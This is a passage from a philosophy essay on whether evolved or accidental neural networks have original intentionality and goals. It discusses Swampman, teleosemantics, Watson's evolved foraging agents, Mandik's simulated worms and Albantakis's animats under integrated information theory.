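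Papineau conceded that actual cases would be different. A theory might explain away a few, but if swamp people were common, beliefs would not be states with a history of selection. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, tries to exploit this concession by restating the objection using only real organisms. Four-weight networks are a weaker threat, since nothing so simple plays the role of a belief. But the response depends on what the world happens to contain, and it would be less secure in a world full of sophisticated machines with no relevant history.

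Papineau returned to a firmer answer in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* (2022), a reply to Peter Schulte. Schulte had pointed out that being H2O explains how water behaves, but a history of selection does not seem to explain how a belief behaves, because Swampman's states behave the same way without one. Papineau replies that a kind is defined by whatever explains why its members share so many features. Selection can produce shared features repeatedly, as it did with sophisticated eyes, which evolved separately in dozens of lineages. Animals that represent their surroundings tend to recognise the same object from many angles, build up a picture of it in stages and adjust their responses by learning. These features occur together because selection favoured animals that fitted their behaviour to their circumstances. Papineau therefore takes that history to be what representation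 is, and concludes that Swampman would not represent anything.

Papineau's argument relies on facts about animals. If engineers built many machines with the same cluster of features, the shared cause would no longer be natural selection alone. One could widen the kind to include things produced by learning and design, or say that the machines belong to a different kind that looks similar. Papineau already counts some learning as selection, but including design would bring the maker's purposes back into the account.

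### Functions without a past

Other philosophers keep the link between content and function but base functions on how a thing is organised now. Timothy Schroeder bases them on regulation, so that a state represents prey if the system that produces it is set up to correct the state whenever it doesn't match whether prey is present. Bence Nanay, who thinks that historical accounts of function are circular, says that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Both accounts allow Swampman to have thoughts from the start. Accounts based on self-maintenance also base functions on what a system is doing now.

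Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that such theories face a dilemma. They all require a system to be disposed to do something, such as correct its own errors. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because it would dissolve in standard conditions, and those exclude the film. A knight in armour, by contrast, really isn't vulnerable, even though there is an ordinary body underneath. One has to decide whether an organism's actual situation is like the film or like the armour:

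- If it is like the armour, content is too easy to lose. A blindfolded person's visual system cannot correct its errors, so on Schroeder's theory the person's visual states would have no content, yet people can have visual images in the dark. On Nanay's theory, a badly injured animal that could do nothing for its fitness would have no representations to guide its actions.
- If it is like the film, the theory needs standard conditions. The eyes must be healthy and properly connected, and there must be light. Hundertmark argues that these are the conditions in which the system works as designed, and that for organisms "designed" refers to past selection. History has then come back in.

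The accidental network illustrates the second difficulty. Suppose someone covers the robot's camera with tape. For the evolved network, the tape is an obstruction because its ancestors had clear cameras. For the accidental network, nothing in the numbers makes a clear camera more normal than a covered one. Nothing even makes this robot the right body for it, since the same numbers might control the vents of a greenhouse.

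Hundertmark leaves room for defining standard conditions without reference to history. For example, they might be the conditions in which a system best keeps itself going. That could work for Swampman, who has a body to keep alive, but a list of numbers on a disk has nothing comparable.

In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, the AI researcher Abram Demski frames the question as a choice between two notions of optimisation. He calls something historically optimised if some process in its past optimised it, and structurally optimised if we can predict its features well by assuming that it serves some purpose well, whatever its origin. Swampman and the accidental network are only structurally optimised.

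Each notion has a consequence that is hard to accept. Gas particles pass through so many arrangements that somewhere, for an instant, some of them will probably spell "1+1=2". If structure is enough for meaning, that patch of gas means something. Requiring history avoids this result, but it also implies that Swampman's first thoughts mean nothing. James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted Demski's post, replied that Swampman, unlike the gas, has one mechanism that produces signals and another that uses them. This is a reasonable distinction, and the accidental network also has both mechanisms once it is running in the robot. But, as Diacoumis acknowledges, the distinction may not settle which of several possible uses determines what a signal means.

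Demski also suggests that Swampman's brain would soon begin to optimise his thoughts as he looked around and worked out where he was. His thoughts would then be historically optimised too, though their history would begin only after the lightning.

### The phylogeny fallacy

Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, objects to using evolution to explain what an individual's mind is like now. Biologists distinguish between asking why a population came to have a trait and asking how the trait develops and works in one animal. Natural selection may answer the first question, but the answer to the second is about cells, nerves and surroundings. Calling a newborn's startle reflex innate does not explain how it develops. Robert Lickliter and Thomas Berry introduced the term "phylogeny fallacy" in 1990 for the mistake of answering the second question with an answer to the first.

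The earlier version of Rama's paper accuses theories based on selected functions of committing this fallacy generally. The later version claims more cautiously that these theories leave a gap. Human hands and beliefs both evolved by natural selection, but hands are not about anything. Something in the present must account for the difference, and selection does not identify it. Mistakes also happen to individuals. When a drug makes someone misperceive a familiar plant, the cause is in that person's body, not in the history of the species. Rama thinks supporters of these theories often fill the gap by treating genes as inherited information that builds the trait, and that they commit the fallacy when they do this.

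Rama uses Swampman to argue that teleosemantics does not explain the present workings of ordinary people, since Swampman has all the same workings and supposedly no thoughts. The more common objection is that teleosemantics gives the wrong answer about Swampman himself.

The best answer is that teleosemantics does not try to explain those workings. A mark in the mud is a footprint only if a foot made it, but that fact does not explain how the mud holds its shape now. Similarly, a history of selection can determine what counts as a mistake without helping to cause it. The drug caused the person to misperceive the plant, and the history explains why this was a misperception. Papineau makes a related distinction between explaining why a trait develops in one individual and explaining why traits occur together across a kind. His theory can also distinguish beliefs from hands, because no part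 of the body uses a hand as a signal about its surroundings, in the way that vervet monkeys use an alarm call. This is a difference in present structure, and the theory requires selection as well.

A drawback of this answer is that if the evolved and accidental robots turn left for the same physical reasons, the evolved robot's history cannot be what makes it turn now. Papineau grants that history may add little to understanding how representation operates today. Selected functions don't give a machine's own thoughts any influence on what it does beyond that of its circuitry.

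### Whether anyone can skip selection

If original intentionality requires a history of selection, an engineer cannot produce it just by writing down the right numbers. Some process has to keep a state because of what that state does. But the process need not take as long as natural evolution did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most supporters of standard teleosemantics also accept functions that come from learning or other kinds of selection within one lifetime. Justin Garson argues that selection can occur without reproduction, if some items last longer than others because of their effects.

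On a generous reading of Garson's idea, selection could be very short. Suppose a researcher generates billions of tiny networks at random and keeps one because it found the charger. The network had no history on its first run, but it runs a second time because of what it did on the first, so its history has begun. More rounds of selection would give more specific functions. When a mutation breaks a useful connection and the robot misses the charger, that network dies out, so over many generations each useful connection gains a history of having helped.

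If history is not necessary, then evolution is only one way to find the right structure, and calculation, training or luck would work too. Engineers might find it faster, but they would still need to know what they were looking for, and none of the theories based on present organisation has settled what that is. Evolution could find the structure without anyone knowing what it was, but the researchers might then be unable to tell that they had it.

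### What a copied file inherits

Suppose a researcher copies the evolved network onto a thousand new robots. These robots have not been through the 5,000 generations of evolution themselves, but a newborn frog has not been through its ancestors' evolution either. The frog's parts have their functions by descent, and the copied network also descends from the evolved one, without any mutation. Swampman's case is different because he must resemble Davidson by coincidence, not because someone copied Davidson.

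So even if history is necessary, each machine does not need to evolve separately. Selection can happen once, and copying can then pass on the results with almost no effort.

However, copying passes on everything, including features that selection never favoured. Papineau points out that copies of *Moby Dick* resemble one another because they all come from the same original. If that original had a misprint, the copies would have it too. Similarly, a useless connection in the evolved network will appear in every copy and still have no function, because a copy inherits a function only where the original had one.

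Functions can change after copying. Penguins' flippers descend from wings but are no longer for flying, so some philosophers count only recent selection. If a company puts the charger-seeking network into a lawnmower, the network at first keeps its old function. An owner who finds it steers well towards sunlit grass may give it a new function, as happened to the coin detector in Panama. If the company then keeps and copies the versions that mow best, the network gains another selected function.

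Memories of particular objects raise a separate question. Suppose the evolved robot has learned that a certain room has a charger, and the researcher copies the whole state of its network into a robot in an identical building elsewhere. If the original's memory is about the charger it found, the copy's memory is plausibly about that charger too, because that charger helped cause both. The copy will drive to the matching room in its own building and may find a charger there, but only by luck. A network that reached the same state by accident would drive to the same place without remembering any charger.

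## Evolved foragers that remember what a container holds

The charger-seeking robot and its accidental twin were imaginary, but researchers have evolved simulated foragers since the early 1990s. Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi worked with small neural networks that moved around a grid looking for food. In *Learning and Evolution in Neural Networks* (Nolfi and colleagues, 1994), each network also learned during its lifetime by practising predicting where the food would be after its next move. Offspring inherited nothing their parents had learned, but populations that practised prediction still became better at finding food.

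An agent that can see its food does not need to remember it. In *The Elementary Nature of Purposive Behavior*, the psychologist John S. Watson (2005) gave his agents a problem that does require memory and claimed that they evolved "intrinsic intentionality", another name for original intentionality.

His agents lived on a 10-by-10 grid that wrapped around, so an agent that left on the right came back on the left. Thirty of the squares held containers, and entering one either benefited or harmed the agent. An agent could see what a container held only briefly and from a distance, and could no longer see the contents by the time it was next to the container.

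A small neural network controlled each agent's movements. Evolution could change the connection strengths and the number of sensory, hidden and memory nodes. A hidden node sits between the sensors and the motors, and a memory node carries a value from one moment to the next. The computer ranked the agents by the benefit they had consumed in a limited lifetime, minus the harm, and the best 20 per cent became the parents of the next generation. Containers covered nearly a third of the squares, so an agent that wandered blindly would keep entering both good and bad ones.

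### Five criteria

Watson used five criteria. The first three are signs that behaviour has a purpose, and the last two are signs that it is intentional:

1. The agent reaches the same end by different means. If it starts to the left of a good container it goes right, and if it starts to the right it goes left.
2. It persists. It keeps going until it reaches the container, even if the first few moves do not get it there.
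3. It is efficient. It takes a short, safe route when one is available.
4. It can act differently in the same situation if its inner state is different. Two agents next to identical closed containers may do different things because they remember different contents.
5. Its behaviour is about something. The inner difference that changes what the agent does has to concern the goal itself, in this case the contents of the container.

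A vending machine meets the fourth criterion. Pressing the button delivers a drink only if someone has just paid, because the machine keeps a record of the money. It also comes close to meeting the fifth, since the record concerns coins that its detector can no longer sense. But the record's intentionality is only derived, like that of the coin detector in Dennett's example. Behaviour can therefore satisfy the two criteria for intentionality without showing that the intentionality is original, so Watson also needed an argument about where the behaviour came from.

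### A toy under a cloth

When the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget covered a toy with a cloth, young babies stopped reaching for it, as if it no longer existed. At about eight months, babies begin to pull the cloth away. A baby who does this might simply like cloths, so a tester also checks whether the baby leaves the cloth alone when nothing is under it. If the baby pulls at the cloth only after watching the toy disappear, the baby probably remembers the toy.

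The test for networks replaces the cloth with a container and the toy with the container's contents. The agent has to move towards a container it can sense because of contents it can no longer sense.

A very simple network could do this. Suppose its memory node holds 1 after the agent sees benefit, −1 after it sees harm, and 0 if it has seen neither. Next to a container, the network calculates 2 × memory − 0.5, and the agent enters if the result is positive and turns away if it is negative. After seeing benefit, it gets 1.5 and enters. After seeing harm, it gets −2.5 and turns away. If it has never looked into the container, it gets −0.5 and also turns away.

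Suppose a mutation changes −0.5 to +0.5. The agent still enters after seeing benefit and turns away after seeing harm, but it also enters containers it knows nothing about. To tell this agent from the original, a tester has to include a container whose contents neither has seen.

By generation 300, all of the selected agents in Watson's experiment behaved purposively. By generation 4,000, 90 per cent passed the test based on Piaget's. In a further test, 67 per cent of these agents behaved as expected if their actions were about what the containers held. More than half of the successful agents had only one hidden node and one memory node. Watson concluded that purposive and intentional behaviour needs much less machinery than people commonly assume.

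A third of the agents failed the further test, which suggests that some did well without tracking the contents in the right way. An agent following a rule such as "enter unless you have seen harm" could score well wherever unknown containers are worth the risk.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote

The connections that made the agents remember what was in a container evolved through selection, and nobody programmed them. This is the main reason for calling the agents' intentionality intrinsic. By contrast, the designer of a thermostat decides in advance what it will respond to and how.

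However, a thing's meaning is not original just because nobody specified the thing in advance. An estate agent might have a computer fit a line to the prices of 500 flats and find that each extra square metre adds 3,000 euros. Nobody chose that number, but it is about prices only because the estate agent uses it that way. A fault in a program can also surprise everyone who worked on it, but nobody thinks the fault has a purpose.

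So the fact that nobody wrote this behaviour is not enough to show that the intentionality is the agent's own. The argument also needs a premise about what makes an inner state meaningful for the agent, and selected functions could supply it. Ancestors whose memory nodes kept track of contents entered more good containers and fewer bad ones, and the computer copied them for that reason. The estate agent's number has no such history. On a teleosemantic view, the memory node's function is to guide the agent by what the agent saw. If someone swaps the contents after the agent has looked, and the agent enters a container that now holds something harmful, it has made a mistake.

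Given this premise, the behavioural tests matter less. An accidental duplicate would pass all of them without any evolutionary history, and an evolved agent with a damaged memory node might fail them all, although the node would still have its function. The tests help establish what the node does in a working agent, but whether that gives the node a meaning of its own depends on its history.

### Who decided what counts as benefit

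The main objection is that Watson designed the agents' evolutionary history, and so seems to have supplied the goal they pursued. He decided that some containers were good to enter. Their "benefit" was a number that a program added to a total, and if he had reversed the signs, the agents would have evolved to seek the other containers.

Inman Harvey, who evolved robot controllers at the University of Sussex, accepts part of this in *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational*. He acknowledges that experimenters design the selection pressures by thinking about the intentional behaviour they want.

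Barandiaran and Moreno, in *On What Makes Certain Dynamical Systems Cognitive*, argue that this method may produce only imitation. They describe a dog, Coggy, who barks at his owner because the owner smells different. An experimenter could evolve a robot that reacts differently when a familiar object has an unfamiliar smell. The robot would outwardly behave like Coggy, but Barandiaran and Moreno do not think this would make it cognitive, because the experimenter chose the fitness function to match the behaviour.

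The charge of imitation is weaker against Watson's agents than against the robot dog. The computer selected them for the benefit they consumed, and they earned no points for passing an infant test. But Watson built a world where remembering would be an advantage, so he had a large part in what evolved.

One reply, which draws on Harvey, is that no agent gets any feedback about its fitness score, so later generations do well only if they inherit a tendency to behave in the right way. Harvey compares this to the way farmers have bred crops and livestock for thousands of years. But the comparison has the same limit as the one with greyhound breeding, because artificial evolution typically starts with random networks, not with animals that natural selection has already shaped.

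A better reply is that selection depends on what the computer does, not on what the experimenter wants. Suppose a typing error in the program swaps benefit and harm, and nobody notices for 4,000 generations. The agents will evolve to seek the containers the experimenter wanted them to avoid. Their memory nodes will have the function of finding those containers, because finding them got the agents' ancestors copied. The experimenter's wish explains why someone ran the program, but it does not determine what the nodes are for.

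Real experiments also show that evolved behaviour can differ from what the experimenter wanted. Harvey gives the example of robots that are meant to cross a crowded floor without bumping into anything and are scored by how far they travel. They typically evolve to spin rapidly in tight circles, which earns a high score without getting them across the floor.

In Mandik, Collins and Vereschagin's *Evolving artificial minds and brains*, the experimenters also scored something different from what the creatures came to seek. Their simulated worms earned fitness only for the total distance they swam in a lifetime. Food did not directly add to fitness, but it replenished a worm's energy and so gave it longer to swim. The worms evolved to find food and stay near it, so it is natural to describe food as their goal, although the fitness function did not include it.

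When the coin detector moved to Panama, its inner state came to mean something else because its new owner wanted different coins. By contrast, if Watson had decided after generation 4,000 that the good containers were bad, the living agents would have gone on seeking them, and their memory nodes would have kept their functions. Only further selection could change those functions. This differs substantially from ordinary derived intentionality. It won't satisfy someone who thinks that any purpose in the history makes the result derived, but that requirement seems too strong. If a couple has a child so that someone can run the family shop, the child's thoughts are still the child's own.

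Another version of the objection does not depend on the experimenter. Barandiaran and Moreno deny that selection of any kind is enough to give a thing purposes. People could select cars for their colour, they point out, but the cars would not have the purpose of pleasing anyone. An explanation also has to show how the selected feature contributes to purposeful behaviour in the system as it is now. Defenders of selected functions can largely agree, since a memory node guides an agent in a way that a car's colour does not guide the car.

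But Barandiaran and Moreno require more than guidance. In their view, a living cell has a purpose of its own because it must keep certain processes going to exist. The transport of chemicals through its membrane keeps their concentrations at levels that its metabolism needs, and the metabolism in turn produces the membrane. If the transport fails, the cell dies, so what is good or bad for the cell depends on the cell itself. A thermostat, by contrast, continues to exist when it fails to keep a room at 23°C.

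Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, make a similar argument, drawing on the philosopher Hans Jonas. Jonas observed that a feedback mechanism exists whether it is running or at rest, but an organism must keep going to exist. Froese and Ziemke infer that nothing matters to machines with sensors, motors and feedback, however well they pursue a target. Watson's agents fit this description. Entering a harmful container lowered an agent's score but did not disrupt any process by which the agent maintained itself. Mandik's worms are a little closer to organisms, because they ran out of energy if they did not eat. But the food did not rebuild their bodies or their networks, which existed because a computer kept them in memory.

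Barandiaran and Moreno suggest evolving agents whose fitness depends on keeping stable an internal variable that drifts unless the agent acts. The standard of success would then be inside the agent, although a person would still have written the fitness function. Other researchers have removed the fitness function and let agents evolve with no stated objective, as the Kempner Institute describes in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*. This answers the objection that a person wrote the fitness function, but an agent evolved this way does not necessarily have to maintain its own body.

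*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* sets an even higher standard for having one's own goals. It requires that a system use its own evaluations to regulate how its goals change, and that those goals not be determined by a static reward function alone. Watson's agents fail this test because what counted as benefit stayed the same throughout. But the requirement would also exclude an animal whose tastes are fixed from birth, and it seems wrong to say that such an animal's hunger is not its own. The ability to revise goals may indicate a more sophisticated agent without being necessary for having goals.

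### How much one memory node can hold

If one hidden node and one memory node are enough to pass these tests, either intentionality is much simpler than most people thought or the tests do not detect it. Mandik and his colleagues took the first view of a similar case, simulated worms based on the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which finds food by swimming towards higher concentrations of a chemical.

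A nematode's two head sensors are so close together that they work as one. If they were farther apart, the worm could tell which signal was stronger and turn towards it. Mandik and colleagues compare the worm's problem to walking in thick fog. You can tell how dense the fog is where you are standing but not in which direction it thins. If you remember that it was denser a minute ago, you can infer that you are on your way out.

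They gave each worm a steering network with one sensor, three nodes in the middle and one output. Evolution could change the strengths of the connections but not the layout. They compared three designs:

- Networks with a sensor and recurrent connections, which feed signals back and so preserve some information about the past.
- Networks with recurrent connections but no sensor.
- Networks with a sensor but no recurrent connections.

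Mandik and his colleagues evolved four populations of each design for 240 million steps of the program. Only the worms with both a sensor and recurrent connections evolved to swim towards food. Worms with a sensor but no recurrent connections did no better than blind ones. The researchers concluded that the feedback signal is a memory of the earlier concentration, and represents that concentration because it carries information about it. They also argued that representation requires a match in structure, with higher signals standing for higher concentrations.

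The experiment is good evidence that the worms needed information about the past, but it is less clear whether this amounts to representation. Harvey holds that X represents Y only if someone uses X to represent Y to someone else. To find representations in a neural network, an observer therefore has to divide it into parts that communicate, and most networks can be divided in many ways, with little reason to prefer one. Harvey also reports that evolved networks typically contain nothing that obviously stands for outside objects.

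This objection has less force against the smallest networks, because there are few ways to divide a network with a single memory node into sender and receiver. One part of the network sets the node when the contents are visible, and another part uses it when they are not. This is close to the sender and receiver that teleosemantics requires, and it allows for error if the contents change after the node is set and before it is used.

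It is harder to say what the node represents. Its high value could mean "there is benefit in that container" or "keep going", since both descriptions fit an agent that sees benefit ahead and walks straight into it. The frog's signal raised the same difficulty, but here an experiment could help. After the agent has looked into a good container, someone could turn the agent to face a different one. If the node only makes it keep going, it will enter the wrong container, whereas an agent that remembers where the benefit was will turn back. To turn back, the agent would need some other way to keep track of its position, because a node that stores only good or bad holds no information about location. An agent that failed this test might still have a very simple representation, but describing its content as "that container" would be too generous.

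A second limitation is that one node leaves little room for separate beliefs and desires. Mandik and his colleagues give the example of George, who opens the refrigerator because he wants a beer, he sees the refrigerator, and he remembers putting beer in it. Each state affects what he does only in combination with the others. If George were afraid of beer, the same memory would keep him away. Watson's agents always did better by entering good containers and avoiding bad ones, so there was no selection pressure to separate what they remembered from what they wanted. In the simple network above, a positive value in the memory node makes the agent enter, whatever else is true of the agent.

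One could separate the two by making the value of the contents depend on the agent's condition. Parisi built a robot with extra inputs for hunger and thirst. If Watson's containers had held food and water, an agent with such inputs would have needed to remember which was which and use that memory differently when hungry and when thirsty. Froese and Ziemke object, correctly, that labelling an input "hunger" does not make a robot hungry. But if an agent that remembered water in a container entered it when thirsty and not when hungry, we would have better reason to call that memory something like a belief than we have for any single memory node in Watson's experiment.

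<!-- Note to the editor: the copy of Watson's article (S3) is not used in this section, because your confirmation that it may be used was still outstanding. Watson's results rest on his abstract (S4); the 30 containers and the list of five criteria come from your brief, and the explanations and examples of the criteria are my own. -->

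## Two evolved networks with equal success and different inner structure

Watson's criteria mostly concern what an agent does. In *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017), the neuroscientist Larissa Albantakis compares two evolved networks that perform the same task equally well. She argues that a goal could matter to one but not to the other, because the networks differ in how their parts affect each other.

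### Catching small blocks and avoiding large ones

Animats are simulated animals with very small brains. Albantakis used animats from an earlier experiment, described in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014). Each animat lived at the bottom of a world 16 squares wide and 36 high. Blocks fell one at a time, drifting left or right by one square at each step. The animat had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. It was three squares wide, with an upward-facing sensor at each end and a blind spot in the middle. It could move one square at a time.

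Each animat's brain had two sensors, up to four hidden elements and two motors. Every element was either on or off, and a logic gate set its next state. The first generation had no connections at all. An animat's fitness was the share of 128 blocks that it dealt with correctly.

Only a large block can cover both sensors at once, so an animat can recognise one from a single moment's input. But to work out which way a block is drifting, the animat has to combine what its sensors detect now with what they detected earlier, which takes memory.

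The researchers ran 50 populations for 60,000 generations each, and 13 of them produced animats with a perfect score. In six of the 13, the hidden elements influenced each other through recurrent connections. Albantakis describes the other seven as feedforward, because signals between their elements went only from the sensors towards the motors. These animats could still remember, because each hidden element had a connection to itself and could hold its own state from one step to the next.

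Animats with perfect scores moved in different ways. Across all runs and generations, those with recurrent connections showed 332 different patterns of behaviour, and those without them showed 44. Every pattern involved catching all the small blocks and avoiding all the large ones, so all the patterns received the same fitness score.

### How much a network represents

One way to look for goals inside a network is to measure how much its internal states reflect its surroundings. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, proposed a measure called R:

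R = H(E:M|S)

E is the state of the environment, M is the state of the network's internal elements and S is the state of its sensors. R is the information that E and M share once S is known. It measures how much the internal elements would help someone predict the environment if they could already read the sensors.

Suppose a block is above an animat's left sensor and is equally likely to be drifting left or right. The sensors leave one bit of uncertainty about the direction. If a hidden element is always on when the block drifts right and off when it drifts left, reading that element removes the uncertainty, and R is 1 bit. If the element matches the direction three times out of four, R is about 0.19 bits. If it just copies the sensor, R is 0. A camera also has an R of 0, because its stored image contains only what came in through the lens.

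Marstaller and his colleagues evolved larger animats, with ten hidden elements, on a similar task. On average, R rose over 10,000 generations as the animats improved. At the end of 200 runs with logic-gate networks, animats with higher scores tended to have higher R. Another 200 runs with ordinary artificial neural networks showed no such relationship, so R is not a reliable sign of success in every kind of network.

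Albantakis has two reasons for thinking that R captures information for the observer and not for the animat. The first is that an observer has to choose which features of the environment to include in E. Marstaller and his colleagues chose four: whether a sensor was active, which side the block was on, how big it was and which way it was moving. They acknowledged that this choice reflected their own idea of what was important.

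Her other reason is that R measures correlation. Suppose the hidden element that tracks direction has no connection to the motors. R would still be 1 bit, because a researcher could read the direction from the element, but removing the element would not change anything the animat does.

Supporters of teleosemantics answer both points. The size and direction of blocks affected which animats the computer copied, regardless of what the researchers thought was important. And an element has the function of tracking direction only if doing so helped its ancestors catch or avoid blocks, so an element with no route to the motors could not have this function. A history of selection can provide both the relevance of these features and the element's function, neither of which R measures. On this view, the hidden elements of a feedforward animat can represent the direction of a block just as well as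 those of a recurrent one.

Albantakis would not accept this. She writes that even if nobody had to choose the features, correlations between the animat's internal states and its environment would not be meaningful to the animat. She thinks we first need to know whether there is an animat to which they could be meaningful.

### Cutting a network in two

To answer that question, Albantakis looks at causes and effects inside the network. An AND gate with two inputs switches on only if both inputs were on. Being on therefore rules out three of the four possible earlier input combinations, while being off rules out only one. These numbers do not depend on what anyone decides to measure. The gate's state can also limit what the elements connected to it do next.

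But the gate has no access to what its inputs mean. Albantakis gives the example of a neuron that fires whenever a person sees a picture of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The neuron receives only electrical signals from other neurons, and nothing in those signals refers to her. Albantakis concludes that meaning for a system has to come from the causal structure of the system as a whole. This requires the system to be a whole, not just a collection of parts that an observer has grouped together.

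Her test for a whole comes from integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004 as a theory of consciousness. Roughly, a researcher divides a set of elements into two groups, blocks the influence of one group on the other, and calculates how much this changes the causes and effects within the set. The researcher repeats this for every possible division, in both directions. The smallest change is the set's integrated information, written Φ (phi).

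Suppose element A sends signals to element B, and B sends nothing back. Blocking B's influence on A then changes nothing, so the smallest change is zero, and Φ is zero too. The same is true of any purely feedforward network, however large, because some part of it is always unaffected by the rest. If B also sends signals to A, blocking either direction makes a difference, and Φ is above zero. An element's connection to itself does not raise Φ above zero, because a single element cannot be divided.

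Albantakis concludes that the feedforward animat's brain is only a cascade of switches. An observer can draw a boundary around it, but no boundary is better than any other. The recurrent animat contains an entity with its own boundary, though this entity is smaller than the animat and, in her example, consists of two hidden elements. The sensors are outside it because nothing in the brain affects them, and the motors because they affect nothing in the brain.

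She does not say that these two elements have goals. They form at most three mechanisms, one for each element and one for the pair, and she thinks these could at best specify something like "this way, not that way" or "same" and "different". She expects having goals to require an enormous number of mechanisms. Only the recurrent animat meets the condition of being integrated.

Her argument relies on the idea that a goal must be a goal for someone, and that an observer's way of dividing up the world cannot create that someone. This is plausible, but it does not lead directly to Φ. Those who think purposes come from self-maintenance, for example, would draw the border around whatever maintains itself.

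### Tasks that need more memory

Albantakis and colleagues also evolved animats on three other tasks, all of which needed more memory. When an animat has to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, every block can cover both sensors, and telling them apart takes a memory of at least three time steps. The best scores at each task were as follows:

| Catch | Avoid | Best integrated network | Best network with Φ = 0 |
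|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 100% (temporarily) | 96.1% |
| 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 97.7% | 89.8% |

On the second task, 22 populations produced perfect animats, and 16 of these had integrated networks. On the hardest task, no animat got a perfect score, but all eight populations that ended above 90 per cent had integrated networks. Disabling one of the sensors in the original task, which made the animats rely more on memory, also led to more integrated networks.

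The fitness function scored animats on the blocks they dealt with, not on integration, which spread where it helped them deal with more blocks. In one run of the original task, a network that had become integrated lost its integration by generation 13,824, and its score rose sharply.

Integration probably helped because the animats could have only four hidden elements. When elements influence each other, combinations of them can perform functions that would otherwise need extra elements. Albantakis and her colleagues accept that a network with Φ = 0 could in principle solve any task if it had enough elements and time. They also could not rule out that four elements without integration would be enough for their hardest task.

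The experiment shows that selection can favour integrated networks when a task requires memory and elements are scarce, but not that it favours them in general. If animats had thousands of hidden elements, the pressure towards integration might disappear.

Integration may have another advantage when circumstances change. In *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, Albantakis and Tononi (2015) took animats perfectly adapted to one task and added blocks of new sizes. When the new rules were consistent with the old ones, the integrated animats lost less fitness and recovered faster, and they were still fitter 30,000 generations later. This is a reason to expect integrated brains to evolve in a varied world, but the measured benefit is again only higher fitness.

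### Reasons to doubt the theory

The claim that the difference between the two animats has anything to do with goals depends on integrated information theory, which many researchers reject. The theory starts from properties it attributes to every conscious experience, such as being unified and existing for the one who has it. From these, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) infers that whatever physically underlies consciousness must have causes and effects within itself and form a whole through them. Someone who thinks a system could have goals without being conscious can accept all of this and still ask why goals need integration.

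Some evidence from human brains fits the theory. When researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse, the electrical response is varied and spreads widely in people who are awake, but in deep sleep or under anaesthesia it is more uniform and stays near the site of the pulse. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, regard this as an important finding that the theory inspired. They add that it fits weaker versions of the theory equally well, and arguably some rival theories too.

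A large experiment published in *Nature* tested integrated information theory against a rival, global neuronal workspace theory. SciTechDaily's *Epic Brain Showdown Reveals Surprising Origins of Human Consciousness* reports that the researchers did not find the sustained connections at the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicts. The rival theory did not do well either. In *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?*, IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng (2025) argue that integrated information theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi and his colleagues replied to an earlier letter from these critics, saying it "had much fervor and little fact" (The New York Times, 2025).

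Integrated information (Φ) can differ between systems that seem to do the same thing. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurrent network and a feedforward chain that produce identical outputs from the same inputs after a fixed delay. The recurrent network has a Φ of 0.28 bits, while the chain's is zero. Tests limited to those inputs and outputs could never tell the two apart, but recording a single internal element would usually do so within about 17 trials.

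Supporters of the theory accept this consequence. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch write that a feedforward system could in principle behave just like a human, within a time limit, and have no consciousness. They note that it would generally need many more elements than a brain, so one might suspect that Φ really measures efficiency.

Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, tested this suspicion by constructing a feedforward twin whose internal states correspond one-to-one with the original's and follow one another in the same order. The two systems differ mathematically only in the patterns of ones and zeros that stand for each state. Hanson and Walker argue that this difference is arbitrary and should not decide whether a system is conscious. A defender can correctly reply that a different pattern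 means different wiring, and so different physical causes, but this does not explain why a goal should matter to a system with one kind of wiring and not to a system with the other.

The animats existed only in a simulation, which raises a further difficulty. Barrett and his colleagues describe the theory as applying to patches of physical matter, but they point out that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems and that nobody has computed it for one. Albantakis and her colleagues calculated Φ for a network of logic gates described by a program. The computer running that program had different parts with different connections, and under the theory, those physical parts determine what is an entity. The recurrent animat might therefore be no more of an entity than the feedforward one, unless someone built its network out of physical gates.

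### Changing a goal from the inside

Another approach looks for a part of the system that stores the goal. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, proposes intervening on a system to test whether it only appears to have goals or has mechanisms that store information about a goal and keep it stable.

Such a test on animats might change which size of block counts as food from trial to trial, with a flash of light at the start indicating "small" or "large". An experimenter lets one animat detect the flash for "small" and an identical animat detect the flash for "large", then copies the states of some hidden elements from the first to the second. If the second animat now catches small blocks and avoids large ones, wherever they fall, the copied elements carry the goal. If it only moves further to the right,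 they carry something else. To test stability, the experimenter could disturb one of these elements mid-trial and see whether the others restore it.

He and colleagues used the same kind of swap on 30 recurrent networks that they had trained, not evolved, to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All were 100 per cent accurate. The smallest group of hidden elements that reliably carried the answer had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Here too, equally successful networks worked differently inside, and the researchers could measure the difference without Φ.

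In the actual experiments, the size of block an animat had to catch never changed during a run. The animat did not need to store its goal separately, because its wiring could combine "catch small blocks" with everything else it did. A swap would probably reveal a memory of the block's direction, and perhaps of its size, but no goal that could be exchanged for another. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) defines goals partly by how they combine with knowledge of the world to guide behaviour. By that standard, neither of Albantakis's animats clearly has a goal, regardless of how integrated its network is.

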